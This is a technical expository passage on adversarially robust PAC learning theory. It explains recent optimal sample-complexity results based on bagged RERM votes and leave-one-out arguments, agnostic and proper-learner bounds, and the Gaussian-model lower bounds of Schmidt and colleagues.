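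The learner next runs boosting, which picks classifiers one after another and puts more weight on the inputs that earlier ones got wrong. Each round needs a classifier with weighted error below 1/3. One always exists because, by ordinary PAC theory, a suitable choice of order d inputs is enough to reach that error, and an RERM trained on the examples those inputs came from labels all those inputs correctly. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are correct at every perturbation of every training example. Finally, the learner keeps only a random selection of order d* classifiers, which estimates the share of correct votes at all inputs simultaneously, closely enough to preserve the majority.

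The output is a vote among order d* classifiers, each of which depends on order d examples, so about d·d* training examples determine the whole vote. A compression bound turns this into a guarantee for new data. If k of the n examples determine a classifier, the other n − k serve as fresh test data, and there are about nᵏ ways to choose the k. A union bound over these choices shows that such a classifier, if it makes no robust errors on the sample, has a true robust error of at most order (k log n + log(1/δ))/n. Setting k = d·d* gives the 2019 rate.

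In the worst case, the factor d* makes the bound exponential in d. For d = 10, the bound can be 2,047 times d/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Yet no known lower bound grew faster than d. The ordinary lower bound carries over when U(x) = {x}, meaning the adversary can't change x. The ordinary rate is also sufficient in that case, so proving a higher lower bound would have required an adversary that can change x.

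There were reasons to suspect that the upper bound was the loose one. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, showed that the 2019 learner is not optimal and constructed an optimal one for each class and perturbation map. Their construction extends the one-inclusion graph, which connects labellings that differ at a single point. It yields a new dimension that determines whether a class is robustly learnable, and they conjectured that this dimension is at most a constant times d. Both 2026 results imply the conjecture.

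### Two ways of bagging

Montasser's learner trains on the order of d* + log(1/δ) classifiers and outputs their majority vote. To train each classifier, it picks a random length t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs RERM on them. This is the bagging heuristic that Larsen analysed for ordinary learning, with RERM instead of ERM and a random t.

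Hanneke and Shaeiri call their method binomial bagging. It runs RERM on every subset of the training set, including the empty one, and takes a vote among the 2ⁿ results. A random subset contains each example with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so its size has a binomial distribution. In practice one would have to sample subsets, but the version that uses all of them is easier to analyse.

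Binomial bagging matches Montasser's rate once a further vote makes its guarantee hold with high probability. In the realizable setting, both learners need order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples for every distribution and every perturbation map, provided they know the map. Hanneke and Shaeiri describe the two works as concurrent and independent. They credit Montasser with reaching the realizable result slightly earlier, but state that they had all their own results before his preprint became public. Neither preprint lists a journal or conference that has reviewed it. Both papers disclose that language models helped develop the ideas, which is one more reason to check the arguments. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the realizable setting is short enough to follow line by line.

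### How a vote handles the counterexample

Suppose n training examples come from one block of the class with the holes, on which every proper learner fails, and all have label 1. Binomial bagging is trained without example i and then votes on the perturbations of xᵢ. No two classifiers share a hole, so at most one classifier in the block is wrong at any given perturbation. The vote can therefore be wrong there only if at least half of the subsets without example i lead to that classifier. Those subsets make up at least a quarter of all subsets of the training set.

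But RERM never returns a classifier with a hole next to an example in its own training data. If a classifier has holes next to r of the n examples, RERM can return it only on subsets that omit all r of them, which make up a fraction 2^(−r) of all subsets. So a classifier that comes from at least a quarter of the subsets has r at most 2. At most four classifiers can each come from that many subsets, so the vote is wrong for at most eight choices of i, however large n is. A single RERM trained without example i could be wrong on that example for every i.

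### The proof for every class

Classifiers in other classes can share errors, so the general proof counts patterns of errors instead of single classifiers. Suppose some classifier in H has no robust errors on the training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). For a subset A of these examples, let h_A be the classifier that RERM returns on A. An index i is a leave-one-out mistake if binomial bagging, trained on the other n − 1 examples, outputs a vote that makes a robust error on (xᵢ, yᵢ). For each such i, fix a witness zᵢ, a point of U(xᵢ) that this vote labels wrongly. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that the number q of leave-one-out mistakes is at most 60d.

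For each mistake i, at least half of the 2^(n − 1) subsets without example i lead to a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ. This is at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ subsets. Averaged over all subsets, h_A is therefore wrong at no fewer than q/4 of the witnesses. Let s be the share of subsets for which h_A is wrong at q/5 witnesses or more. These subsets contribute at most q errors each and the others fewer than q/5, so

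q/4 ≤ sq + (1 − s)q/5,

which means that s is at least 1/16.

Now list, for each classifier in H, the witnesses at which it is wrong. The witnesses and their correct labels are fixed, so such a list is the same thing as a labelling of q points, and by Sauer's lemma there are at most (eq/d)ᵈ different lists when q ≥ d. At least 1/16 of the subsets lead to a list with q/5 or more errors. One particular list of this kind must therefore come from at least a fraction

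1/(16(eq/d)ᵈ)

of all subsets.

However, a long list of errors can't come from many subsets. If A contains example i, then h_A is right on all of U(xᵢ), because RERM finds a classifier without robust errors on A whenever there is one. In particular h_A is right at zᵢ. A subset whose classifier is wrong at zᵢ must therefore omit example i, and all subsets with the same list must omit the same q/5 or more examples. At most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do that. Comparing the two fractions gives

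2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)ᵈ.

At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096ᵈ and the right side is about 16 · 163ᵈ. For d = 1 these are 4,096 and about 2,610, and the gap is larger for larger d, so the inequality fails at q = 60d. It also fails for every larger q, because the left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only like a power of q. Therefore q is less than 60d. The remaining cases are trivial. If q < d, there is nothing to prove, and if d = 0, H contains only one classifier, which makes no mistakes here.

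The argument so far assumes nothing about where the examples come from. To bound the error on new data, we draw n + 1 examples from the distribution and remove one at random. Binomial bagging trained on the remaining n makes a robust error on the removed example with probability at most 60d/(n + 1). The removed example is equivalent to a new draw from the distribution, so the expected robust error of binomial bagging is at most 60d/n. This bound doesn't depend on the size of U(x), because the proof uses only one witness from each perturbation set.

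Ordinary learning is the case U(x) = {x}, so the same argument also gives a new and much shorter proof that some learner avoids the logarithmic factor that ERM can't always avoid.

### The supremum and the average change places

Montasser's proof explains more directly why a vote does what one RERM cannot. Let h_S be the classifier that RERM returns on a training set S. The expected robust error of a single RERM is

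the average over (x, y) and S of sup 1[h_S(z) ≠ y],

where the supremum runs over all z in U(x), and 1[…] is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The adversary chooses z after seeing h_S. In the counterexample this average stays above 1/4 for every n. For a vote over many training sets, the relevant quantity is instead

the average over (x, y) of sup P_S[h_S(z) ≠ y],

where P_S is the probability over the draw of S. Here the adversary has to find a single z that works against a large share of the classifiers. A vote is wrong at z only if at least half of them are wrong there, so its robust error is at most twice this second quantity.

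The second quantity is small for every class of finite VC dimension. For each x, let φ(x) be the perturbation that the largest share of the classifiers h_S gets wrong (or one that comes arbitrarily close, if no largest share exists). The map φ depends on the distribution of the training sets but not on any particular S, so it is fixed, and the classifiers h(φ(x)), with h in H, form an ordinary class of VC dimension at most d. RERM makes no robust errors on S, so h_S(φ(x)) makes no ordinary errors on S and is therefore an ERM for this class. The 1989 bounds then limit its average error to order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

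This argument fails for a single RERM. The worst perturbation of x then depends on S, so no fixed φ describes the adversary. The analysis has to return to the robust loss class, whose VC dimension can be infinite.

Montasser removes the logarithm using a recent bound for ordinary ERMs, due to Aden-Ali and co-authors (2024) and to Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026). Under this bound, the square of the share of classifiers that are wrong at a random point is at most of order d/n on average. A majority vote errs only where at least half of the classifiers are wrong, and there the square is at least 1/4, so bounding the average square also bounds the vote's error.

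A learner has only one training set, so the proof replaces the fresh samples with bootstrap samples, treating the n training examples as the whole population. A draw of n − 1 examples with replacement misses a given example i with probability at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent. As in the other proof, only classifiers trained without example i can be wrong on its perturbations. If at least half of those classifiers are wrong at some perturbation, then at least 18 per cent of all the bootstrap classifiers are wrong there. By the bound on the average square, this can happen for at most order d of the n examples, so Montasser also gets order d leave-one-out mistakes.

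### From an average to high confidence

An expected error of 60d/n does not guarantee the optimal rate, because the learner may still do badly on rare training sets. Markov's inequality limits the error to 60d/(nδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Keeping this bound equal to the expected error with a failure probability of one in a million would require a million times more data, whereas the optimal rate only adds log(1/δ) to d. A sharper inequality would not always solve the problem, because some learners based on the one-inclusion graph have the optimal expected error but perform poorly when the guarantee must hold with high probability, as Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*. They solve it by combining learners trained on different prefixes of the data, and both 2026 preprints use the same method.

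For binomial bagging, suppose we train a vote f_t on the first t examples, for every t from n/4 to n − 1, and test it on example t + 1. Given the first t examples, the probability that f_t fails its test is exactly its robust error. The number of failed tests is therefore close to the sum of the robust errors of the f_t.

We can also go through the tests in reverse. Suppose we know which examples are the first t + 1, but not their order. Each is then equally likely to be the last, and at most 60d of them are leave-one-out mistakes, so f_t fails with probability at most 60d/(t + 1). Summing over t bounds the expected number of failures by 60d · ln 4, or about 83d, no matter how large n is. Random fluctuations can raise the total, but only by a constant factor and an added term of order log(1/δ), because each failure is a rare yes/no event.

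There are about 3n/4 of these votes f_t, so their average robust error is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n. The learner outputs the majority vote of the f_t. If this majority vote is wrong at some perturbation, at least half of the f_t are wrong there too, so its robust error is at most twice their average.

Montasser's learner does all this in a single vote, since each bootstrap sample comes with its own random t. The dual VC dimension still determines how many classifiers must vote, but it no longer affects the number of examples needed. In the compression argument, each additional voter made the output depend on more examples, which weakened the guarantee. In the leave-one-out argument, adding voters doesn't weaken the guarantee, even if there are 2ⁿ of them.

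### The agnostic rate

If no classifier in H is free of robust errors, the benchmark is R*, the lowest robust error in the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that their agnostic learner has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a robust error of at most

R* + C(√(R*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a universal constant. Theorists call this a first-order bound because it improves as R* shrinks. At R* = 0 it is the realizable rate, and since R* is at most 1, it is never worse than the usual agnostic rate of (d + log(1/δ))/ε². For an excess risk of ε, it requires order

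(d + log(1/δ))(R*/ε² + 1/ε)

examples. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and the small confidence term, this is 300,000 examples if R* is 2 per cent and 3.1 million if R* is 30 per cent. The second case is a realistic worry, because R* is itself a robust error. It can be large even if H contains a classifier that makes almost no mistakes on unperturbed inputs.

The lower bound again comes from ordinary learning, which is the special case U(x) = {x}. A matching upper bound for ordinary learning had appeared only a month earlier, in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Engelund Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026). That paper determined the ordinary agnostic rate up to constants for every fixed error level of the best classifier. Hanneke and Shaeiri use one of its lemmas in the last step of their proof.

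A simple majority vote is too crude in the agnostic setting. Suppose that for 60 per cent of the examples the adversary can find a perturbation at which 51 per cent of the classifiers are wrong, and that on the other examples all classifiers are right everywhere. At the worst perturbation, about 31 per cent of the votes are wrong on average, yet the majority vote fails on 60 per cent of the examples. The learner can do better by changing the cut-off on an input's score, which is the share of classifiers that label it 1. If it predicts 1 only where the score is at least 0.52, it gets every example with label 0 right. If it lowers the cut-off to 0.48, it gets every example with label 1 right. No example defeats both cut-offs, so one of them fails on at most 30 per cent of the examples.

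The agnostic learner therefore keeps the scores and learns the cut-off. It computes the binomial-bagging score on the first t examples, for each t from about n/3 to 2n/3, and averages these scores. It then chooses the cut-off that gives the fewest robust errors on the last third of the data.

The analysis again compares retained and omitted examples. Let pᵢ be the share of wrong votes at the worst perturbation zᵢ of example i, when the score comes from all the other examples. Let r be the smallest number of robust errors that any classifier in H makes on the whole sample. Now choose a subset A at random. On the examples in A, RERM makes no more robust errors than the best classifier for the whole sample, which is at most r/2 on average. On the omitted examples, h_A is wrong at (p₁ + … + pₙ)/2 of the points zᵢ on average. The difference between the two counts is a sum of errors with random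 signs, plus for an omitted example and minus for a retained one. Since the points zᵢ are fixed, the ordinary Rademacher complexity of H limits this difference, and the result is

p₁ + … + pₙ ≤ r + c√(dn)

for some constant c.

The term √(dn) is acceptable when r is of order n, but it would make the bound too loose when r is small. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore subtract a small amount α from each pᵢ and sum only the positive remainders. If w examples have pᵢ above α, the remainders add up to at most r + c√(dw) − αw. The last two terms add up to at most c²d/(4α) for any w, so the extra term no longer grows with the sample size.

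Learning the cut-off makes this subtraction possible. The cut-offs that fail on an example with a share p of wrong votes form an interval of length p at one end of the scale from 0 to 1. At most p − α of that interval (or nothing, if p is below α) lies between α and 1 − α. Averaged over all cut-offs in this middle range, the robust error is therefore at most the average of this remainder divided by 1 − 2α, and the best cut-off does at least as well as the average one. The learner needs little data to find it, because only one score per example matters: the highest in U(x) if the label is 0, and the lowest if the label is 1. Choosing the cut-off is therefore an ordinary learning problem of VC dimension 1.

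Altogether, the robust error is at most (1 + 10α)R* plus a term of order (d + log(1/δ))/(αn). Increasing α raises the first term and lowers the second, and choosing α to minimize their sum gives the first-order bound. The learner doesn't use α, and it doesn't need to know d or R*.

Montasser's agnostic bound is weaker:

R* + C√((d log² n + log(1/δ))/n).

He uses a reduction to the realizable case from the 2019 paper. One run of RERM finds the largest part of the sample on which some classifier has no robust errors. Boosting then combines several bagged votes, each trained to a modest accuracy, into one that is correct on all of that part. The number of boosting rounds grows like log n, and the compression bound contributes another log n. This puts a factor of log² n under the square root, which is about 260 for n = 10 million, so the leading term is about 16 times √(d/n). The bound also doesn't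 improve when R* is small. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri, combining their realizable learner with this reduction would add log factors in the same way.

### Consequences for earlier bounds and for proper learners

The new rate replaces several bounds that depended on the size or shape of the perturbation sets. If U(x) has at most k points, the vote removes the log k factor, which proper learners can't always avoid.

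Other work had made the problem easier by giving the learner some tolerance. The adversary can move inputs by r, but the learner only has to compete with the best classifier against a larger radius (1 + α)r. Montasser reports that the best earlier bound, by Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, was of order d(log d + p log(1 + 1/α))/ε, up to logarithms. For images with p = 3,072 values and a tolerance of 10 per cent (α = 0.1), the term with p multiplies d by about 7,400. The bound for the vote avoids this factor and doesn't require any tolerance.

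Binomial bagging also leads to proper learners for classes H whose projection number k is finite. The projection number is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for every finite collection of classifiers from H, some member of H agrees with their majority at every point where fewer than a fraction 1/k of them disagree with it. The learner outputs this member instead of the vote. This member can be wrong at a witness only if at least a fraction 1/k of the classifiers are wrong there, so the same counting as before limits the leave-one-out mistakes to order kd log k. Hanneke and Shaeiri thus obtain a proper robust learner that needs order (kd log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting. Even for ordinary learning, the previous bound of this type, from 2020, had k² in place of k and also multiplied log(1/δ) by k².

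The class with the holes has no finite projection number. No two different classifiers from the same block share a hole, so in a large collection of them, at most one differs from the majority at any point. No classifier in the class can satisfy the condition, because it would have to match the majority everywhere, and the majority has no holes while every classifier in the class has at least one.

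## What the matching rate leaves open

The 2026 results determine how the number of examples grows with d, ε and δ for the worst-case class, distribution and perturbation map. They leave open the absolute number of examples, the number a particular map requires, how much computation the learner needs, and what more it needs to output a single classifier from H instead of a vote.

### The constant

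For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the bound 60d/n on the expected robust error of binomial bagging guarantees error at most ε with 6 million examples. The lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues is about 3,100 examples. The two numbers differ by a factor of more than 1,900, even though the rate is tight up to constants.

Most of this gap comes from the proofs. The constant 60 has to work even for d = 1, and at d = 1,000 the inequality behind it already gives 33d. Hanneke and Shaeiri also mention that the proof can be finished with information theory instead of counting, and working out the constant for that version gives a still smaller number. For each leave-one-out mistake i, at least a quarter of all subsets lead to a classifier that is wrong at the witness zᵢ, and all of these subsets omit example i. Knowing whether the classifier is wrong at zᵢ therefore provides at least 0.31 bits of information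 about whether the subset omits i. The omissions are independent coin tosses, so the list of errors at all q witnesses provides at least 0.31q bits. But there are at most (eq/d)ᵈ such lists, so a list can't contain more than d log₂(eq/d) bits. This limits q to about 18d, which reduces the requirement to 1.8 million examples for the same learner.

The lower bound also improves if each of the d − 1 rare points has probability 1/(n + 1). A sample of size n then misses a given rare point with probability at least 1/e, and when it does, the learner guesses that point's label wrongly half the time. The expected error is therefore at least (d − 1)/(2e(n + 1)), so an expected error of 1 per cent requires about 18,400 examples, which leaves a factor of about 100 between the lower and upper bounds.

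The gap is smaller for ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues report that a 1994 learner by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth has an expected error of at most d/n, so 100,000 examples are enough here. Li, Long and Srinivasan proved in 2001 that no general bound in terms of d and n can improve on this by more than a factor that tends to one. The best constant for the expected error is therefore 1 in ordinary learning, but in robust learning it is only known to be between 1 and about 18.

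High confidence requires more samples. With the constants Montasser works out for the argument that uses prefixes of the data, requiring a failure probability of 1 per cent raises the 6 million to about 50 million and the 1.8 million to about 15 million.

A specific class can do far better. The support vector machine (SVM) picks the separating hyperplane that is farthest from the nearest training examples. At most d of the examples determine this hyperplane, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, prove that its ordinary error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, below

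2(d ln 4 + ln(1/δ))/(n − 2d).

For d = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, this gives about 280,000 examples. The formula comes from cutting the sample into 2d blocks. The examples that determine the hyperplane lie in at most d of them, so the other d blocks, about half the sample, are fresh test data on which the SVM makes no mistakes. There are fewer than 4ᵈ ways to choose d blocks out of 2d, and a union bound over these choices produces the term d ln 4.

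The same argument holds if "mistake" means a robust mistake against a Euclidean adversary. If some half-space has every training example on its correct side and more than r from the boundary, the SVM's half-space does too. So 280,000 examples are also enough to learn half-spaces robustly against this adversary, and the learner is proper.

### One map instead of the worst map

The rate d/ε is optimal for the worst perturbation map, but a particular map can require far fewer examples. Montasser and colleagues give the example of linear classifiers through the origin on inputs with infinitely many features, where the adversary can change all but the first k features arbitrarily. The VC dimension is infinite, but on the order of k examples are enough for a fixed accuracy, because the learner can ignore the other features.

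To exploit the map, a learner may need to know it at inputs outside the training set. Montasser and colleagues call a learner local if it knows only the perturbation sets of its training examples. Both 2026 learners are local because RERM needs no other perturbation sets.

Their example of what a local learner can miss uses groups of three points. One point always has label 1, one always has label 0, and classifiers in H may label the middle point either way. In each group, the adversary can reach the middle point from only one of the other two, and a coin toss decides which. A learner that knows which points the adversary can reach gives each middle point the label of the point from which it can be reached, and needs no training data. A local learner with m examples from 3m groups has to guess in the groups it has not seen, so for some outcome of the coin tosses its expected robust error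 is at least 1/6. The example requires a class of infinite VC dimension. If the VC dimension d is finite, the 2026 rate limits how much a local learner can lose.

The learner that Montasser and colleagues constructed in 2022 adapts to the map. It extends the one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth used to obtain their bound of d/n. The original graph has one vertex for each labelling of n fixed inputs that H can produce, and an edge between any two labellings that differ at a single input. A learner that is given the other n − 1 labels must choose between the two ends of an edge, so it can be represented by an arrow on every edge, pointing to its choice. It errs on an input if the arrow points away from the true labelling. The arrows can be placed so that at most d of them leave any vertex, so the learner makes at most d leave-one-out mistakes.

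With an adversary this no longer works, because the test input is a perturbation instead of a random draw. Two perturbations of the same x can also lead to different graphs and thus to different predictions. The global one-inclusion graph therefore includes all possible data sets at once, with one vertex for each set of n labelled examples on which some classifier in H makes no robust errors. An edge joins two data sets if they share n − 1 examples and the remaining two, (x, 1) and (x′, 0), have a perturbation z in common. A learner that has seen the shared examples and receives z can be right for only one of the two data sets, and an arrow on the edge points to that one. If k is the largest number of examples in any one data set that have at least one arrow leading away, the learner's expected robust error is at most k/n.

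The optimal learner places the arrows to make the largest count as small as possible. For every class and every map, its expected robust error with 2n − 1 examples is at most four times that of any other learner with n examples. The optimal learner has to consider every possible data set, so it is useful mainly for proofs.

The graph also defines a dimension D, the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has the following property: under every placement of arrows, some data set has at least n/3 examples with arrows leading away. The sample complexity for a given class and map is at least of order D/ε and at most of order (D/ε) log²(D/ε), plus a term for confidence. The squared logarithm is about 130 when D/ε is 100,000, so the sample complexity for a given map is known less precisely than the worst-case rate.

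Montasser and colleagues' conjecture that D is at most a constant times d follows almost immediately from Hanneke and Shaeiri's leave-one-out bound. We can orient each edge by training binomial bagging on the n − 1 examples its two data sets share and pointing the arrow to the data set whose label at z matches the vote. An example then has an outgoing arrow only if it is a leave-one-out mistake. No data set has more than 60d such mistakes, so D is at most 180d.

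Another of their conjectures is that, for fixed ε and δ, the sample complexity has the order of the full-degree dimension, a simpler number that does not involve arrows. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri, this was still open in September 2026. The full-degree dimension is the largest n for which there is a finite collection of data sets of size n where every example in every data set lies on an edge to another member of the collection. If U(x) = {x}, it equals the VC dimension, because a collection in which every single label can flip must contain all 2ⁿ labellings. A proof of the conjecture would make it easier to show that a particular map is hard, since one would only have to find such a collection.

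### How many runs of RERM

The 2019 learner needed on the order of nᵈ runs of RERM, or about 10⁵⁰ when d = 10 and n = 100,000. Montasser's bagged vote needs only on the order of d* + log(1/δ) runs, which can be done in parallel. For half-spaces d* equals d, but for some classes with d = 10 it is 2,047. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy showed in 2026 that a majority vote of three ERMs attains the optimal rate in ordinary learning, so one might hope that robust learning also needs far fewer than d* runs.

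Montasser proves that this is impossible for a learner that has access to the class only through RERM. For every d and every sample size n, there are classes with d* = 2^(d + 1) − 1 on which any such learner that makes only d* − 1 calls can have robust error above 20 per cent with probability at least 1/3.

The proof uses the class with the largest possible d*, which has K classifiers f₁, …, f_K. At every input, the classifiers all give the same default label, with at most B = 2ᵈ − 1 exceptions. For this class, d* = 2B + 1.

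One classifier, the target, never makes a robust error. Each example comes with a label y and a random list A, which never contains the target but contains each other classifier with probability just below 1. The adversary can substitute any input that has default label y and whose exceptions all belong to A, so fᵢ makes a robust error on the example exactly when i is in A. All classifiers except the target therefore fail on almost every new example. But K is so large that many of them happen to make no robust errors on the training set, and the learner can't distinguish the target from these. RERM may return any of them, so 2B calls to it will almost certainly not return the target.

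If the 2B classifiers the learner received are all different, no vote or other combination of them can match the target on every input. If we split them into two groups of B, one input has default label 1 and the first group as its exceptions, and another has default label 0 and the second group as its exceptions. The first group labels both inputs 0 and the second group labels both 1, so any combination of the classifiers gives the two inputs the same label, but the target labels them 1 and 0. The learner can't look up the inputs' default labels either, because the input space consists of many shuffled copies of the same inputs, and a new example almost always comes from a copy that the training set did not contain.

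The adversary substitutes the first input if the new example has label 1 and the second if it has label 0. Whatever the learner predicts at these two inputs, it is wrong about half the time, and its expected robust error is above 49 per cent. This argument would fail with one more call, because one group of the 2B + 1 classifiers would have at least B + 1 members, and a list of exceptions can't be that long.

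These classes are very large, with K about 10⁶³⁷ for d = 10 and 100 training examples. The result also depends on the learner not knowing which of many similar classes it faces, because a learner with a full description of the class could work out what RERM would return without calling it.

Even a single run of RERM can be computationally hard. For half-spaces in the realizable setting it is a convex problem, since the learner only has to find weights w and an offset b with y(w·x + b) ≥ r‖w‖ for every example. In the agnostic setting, finding the half-space with the fewest errors is NP-hard even without an adversary. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, gave a proper algorithm with an approximation guarantee and a nearly matching hardness result. They found that the problem is provably harder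 when the adversary can move every coordinate by up to r than when the perturbation has a bounded t-norm with t between 2 and infinity. The sample complexity for half-spaces does not reflect this difference, because neither kind of adversary changes its order.

### The price of a proper learner

A vote among 2,047 classifiers also requires evaluating all of them for every prediction. A proper learner outputs just one. Its general guarantee is Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound of order (kd log k + log(1/δ))/ε, where k is the projection number. Bousquet and colleagues introduced this number for ordinary learning and computed it for several classes. It is d + 1 for half-spaces, and 3 for intervals if the class includes unbounded and empty ones.

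The projection number can depend on a single classifier. Suppose H consists of the classifiers on the whole numbers that assign the label 1 to exactly one number. Then k is infinite because, as in the class with the holes, no member of H matches the majority, which is 0 everywhere. Adding the classifier that is 0 everywhere reduces k to 2.

The bound with k is far from tight for half-spaces. At d = 1,000, kd log k is about 6,900 times d, but the SVM, which is a proper learner, needs only on the order of d/ε examples for ordinary error.

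The general lower bound is much smaller. For finite classes, Bousquet and colleagues show that when ε is at most 1/k, a proper learner needs at least order (d + log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. Their proof uses k inputs with a labelling that no classifier in H produces, although changing any single label gives a labelling that some classifier in H does produce. For half-planes, an example is the four corners of a square, with two opposite corners labelled 1 and the other two labelled 0.

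Suppose the data distribution is uniform over all but one of these k inputs, and the target differs from the forbidden labelling only at the missing input. Every classifier in H must differ from that labelling at some input. A proper learner can avoid an error only by differing at the missing input, which it can identify only after seeing all the others. This takes on the order of k log k draws, or (1/ε) log k when ε is about 1/(2k). In the class with the holes, proper learners fail for a similar reason, because every classifier must have its holes somewhere. In ordinary learning, requiring a proper learner raises the sample complexity by at most a logarithmic factor.

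### Easier goals

Giving the learner some tolerance, or requiring it to resist only most perturbations, can let simpler learners work. Neither relaxation can improve the worst-case order d/ε, because ordinary learning remains a special case of both.

A tolerant learner competes only with the best classifier at the larger radius (1 + α)r. Before classifying a test input z, it can move z to a point of a fixed grid at most αr away. If z is within r of x, this grid point is within (1 + α)r of x, so a classifier that is robust at the larger radius is correct there. The adversary can choose only among the finitely many grid points near x, so the bound for finitely many perturbations applies. In p dimensions, the logarithm of the number of these points is of order p log(1 + 1/α).

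A single run of RERM is then enough. The bagged vote needs on the order of d* runs but avoids the factor p log(1 + 1/α). The learner with the grid is not quite proper, because moving the inputs changes the classifier. Hanneke and Shaeiri report that Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner proved in 2025 that fully proper learning can remain impossible despite the tolerance, even for a class of VC dimension 1. The guarantee is also weaker in the agnostic setting, because the lowest robust error in H may be much higher at the larger radius than at r.

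*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) studies probabilistic robustness, which lies between average-case and worst-case performance. A classifier fails on x only if it misclassifies more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations in U(x), measured, for instance, under the uniform distribution on a ball. In the class with the holes, each hole is a single point, which a random perturbation hits with probability zero. Every classifier in the right block then succeeds on every example, so a proper learner now succeeds on the distributions where it previously failed, and it needs only as many samples as in ordinary learning.

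This does not work for every class, because a classifier's share of misclassified perturbations can already be close to the limit ρ. Suppose that all classifiers in a block share a region of errors that fills exactly a fraction ρ of each ball, and that each hole has a small positive volume outside this region. A hole then raises the share of misclassified perturbations to just above ρ, and a proper learner with n examples fails as before. The shared region adds nothing to the block's VC dimension, since the classifiers all give the same labels there.

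## Tight bounds when the data model is known

A distribution-free rate must hold even for distributions that are unlikely in practice. With a fixed model of the data, theorists can calculate how many examples a particular learner needs and compare this with the best that any learner could do. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) did this for two Gaussian classes and found that robustness can require more examples than ordinary accuracy, by a ratio that grows like the square root of the dimension, up to a logarithmic factor. The 2026 results found that robustness does not worsen the worst-case rate. Both findings are correct, because the 2018 result is for a specific data model rather than the worst case.

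### Two Gaussian classes

The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + σg,

where θ is an unknown vector of p numbers and g is standard Gaussian noise, independent in each coordinate. The vector θ has length √p, so a typical coordinate of it has size about 1. The noise level σ is of order p^(1/4), which in high dimension is much more than 1. Each coordinate alone says almost nothing about the label, but all of them together determine it almost perfectly. The adversary may add any amount between −r and r to each coordinate.

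A learner who knows θ can use the classifier sign(θ·x), whose margin y(θ·x) has mean p and standard deviation σ√p. For example, when p = 1,000,000, σ = 20 and r = 1/2, the mean is 50 standard deviations above zero, so this classifier practically never errs without an attack.

A learner can estimate θ because yx is a noisy copy of it. The average w of yx over n training examples equals θ plus Gaussian noise of size σ/√n in each coordinate. On a new example, the margin y(w·x) has mean w·θ, which is close to p, and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is close to √p·√(1 + σ²/n). The mean is therefore

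√p / (σ√(1 + σ²/n))

standard deviations above zero. For n = 1 this is 2.5 in the example, so a single training example gives an ordinary error of 0.6 per cent. For large p, one example is enough for an error of 1 per cent whenever σ is at most about 0.65 p^(1/4). Schmidt and colleagues chose this noise level so that ordinary learning would need only one example.

The attack lowers the margin by r‖w‖₁, so noise in w does much more damage here. With one training example, the coordinates of w are almost entirely noise of size 20. Their absolute values add up to about 16p, so an attack with r = 1/2 can subtract 8p from a margin of only about p. Averaging more examples shrinks the noise. Since ‖w‖₁ is at most √p‖w‖, the attack lowers the margin by at most rp√(1 + σ²/n), which is less than p once n exceeds r²σ²/(1 − r²). The remaining margin must also absorb the noise in the new example, but this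 matters less as p grows. For small r, averaging therefore needs on the order of r²σ² examples, or r²√p.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that 64r²√p examples are enough for a robust error of 1 per cent if σ is at most p^(1/4)/32 and r lies between p^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For smaller r, one example is enough for robustness too.

### Why every learner needs more data

For the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw each coordinate of θ from a standard Gaussian, so the length of θ is close to √p. Given n training examples, θ is Gaussian by Bayes' rule, with mean m equal to n/(n + σ²) times the average of yx over those examples. Given the same training data, a new input with label y is therefore also Gaussian, with mean ym.

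The adversary subtracts m from every input with label +1 and adds it to every input with label −1. Both classes now have the same distribution, centred at zero, so every classifier is wrong half the time on average. No lower bound on the error could be higher than one half, because a constant classifier is always right about one class.

The adversary can do this only if no coordinate of m is larger than r. The coordinates of m are independent Gaussians with standard deviation √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of p standard Gaussians is about √(2 ln p). The attack is therefore usually possible as long as n is below about

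r²σ²/(2 ln p).

The published corollary uses 8 instead of 2, which makes the attack possible with probability at least 1 − 1/p. As in the earlier lower bounds, some fixed θ is at least as bad for the learner as the average. With σ of order p^(1/4), every learner needs at least on the order of r²√p/log p examples.

This adversary applies the same shift to every input in a class, regardless of the classifier. The lower bound therefore also holds when nobody tampers with inputs but the class means move by up to r per coordinate between training and testing.

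### Where the logarithm comes from

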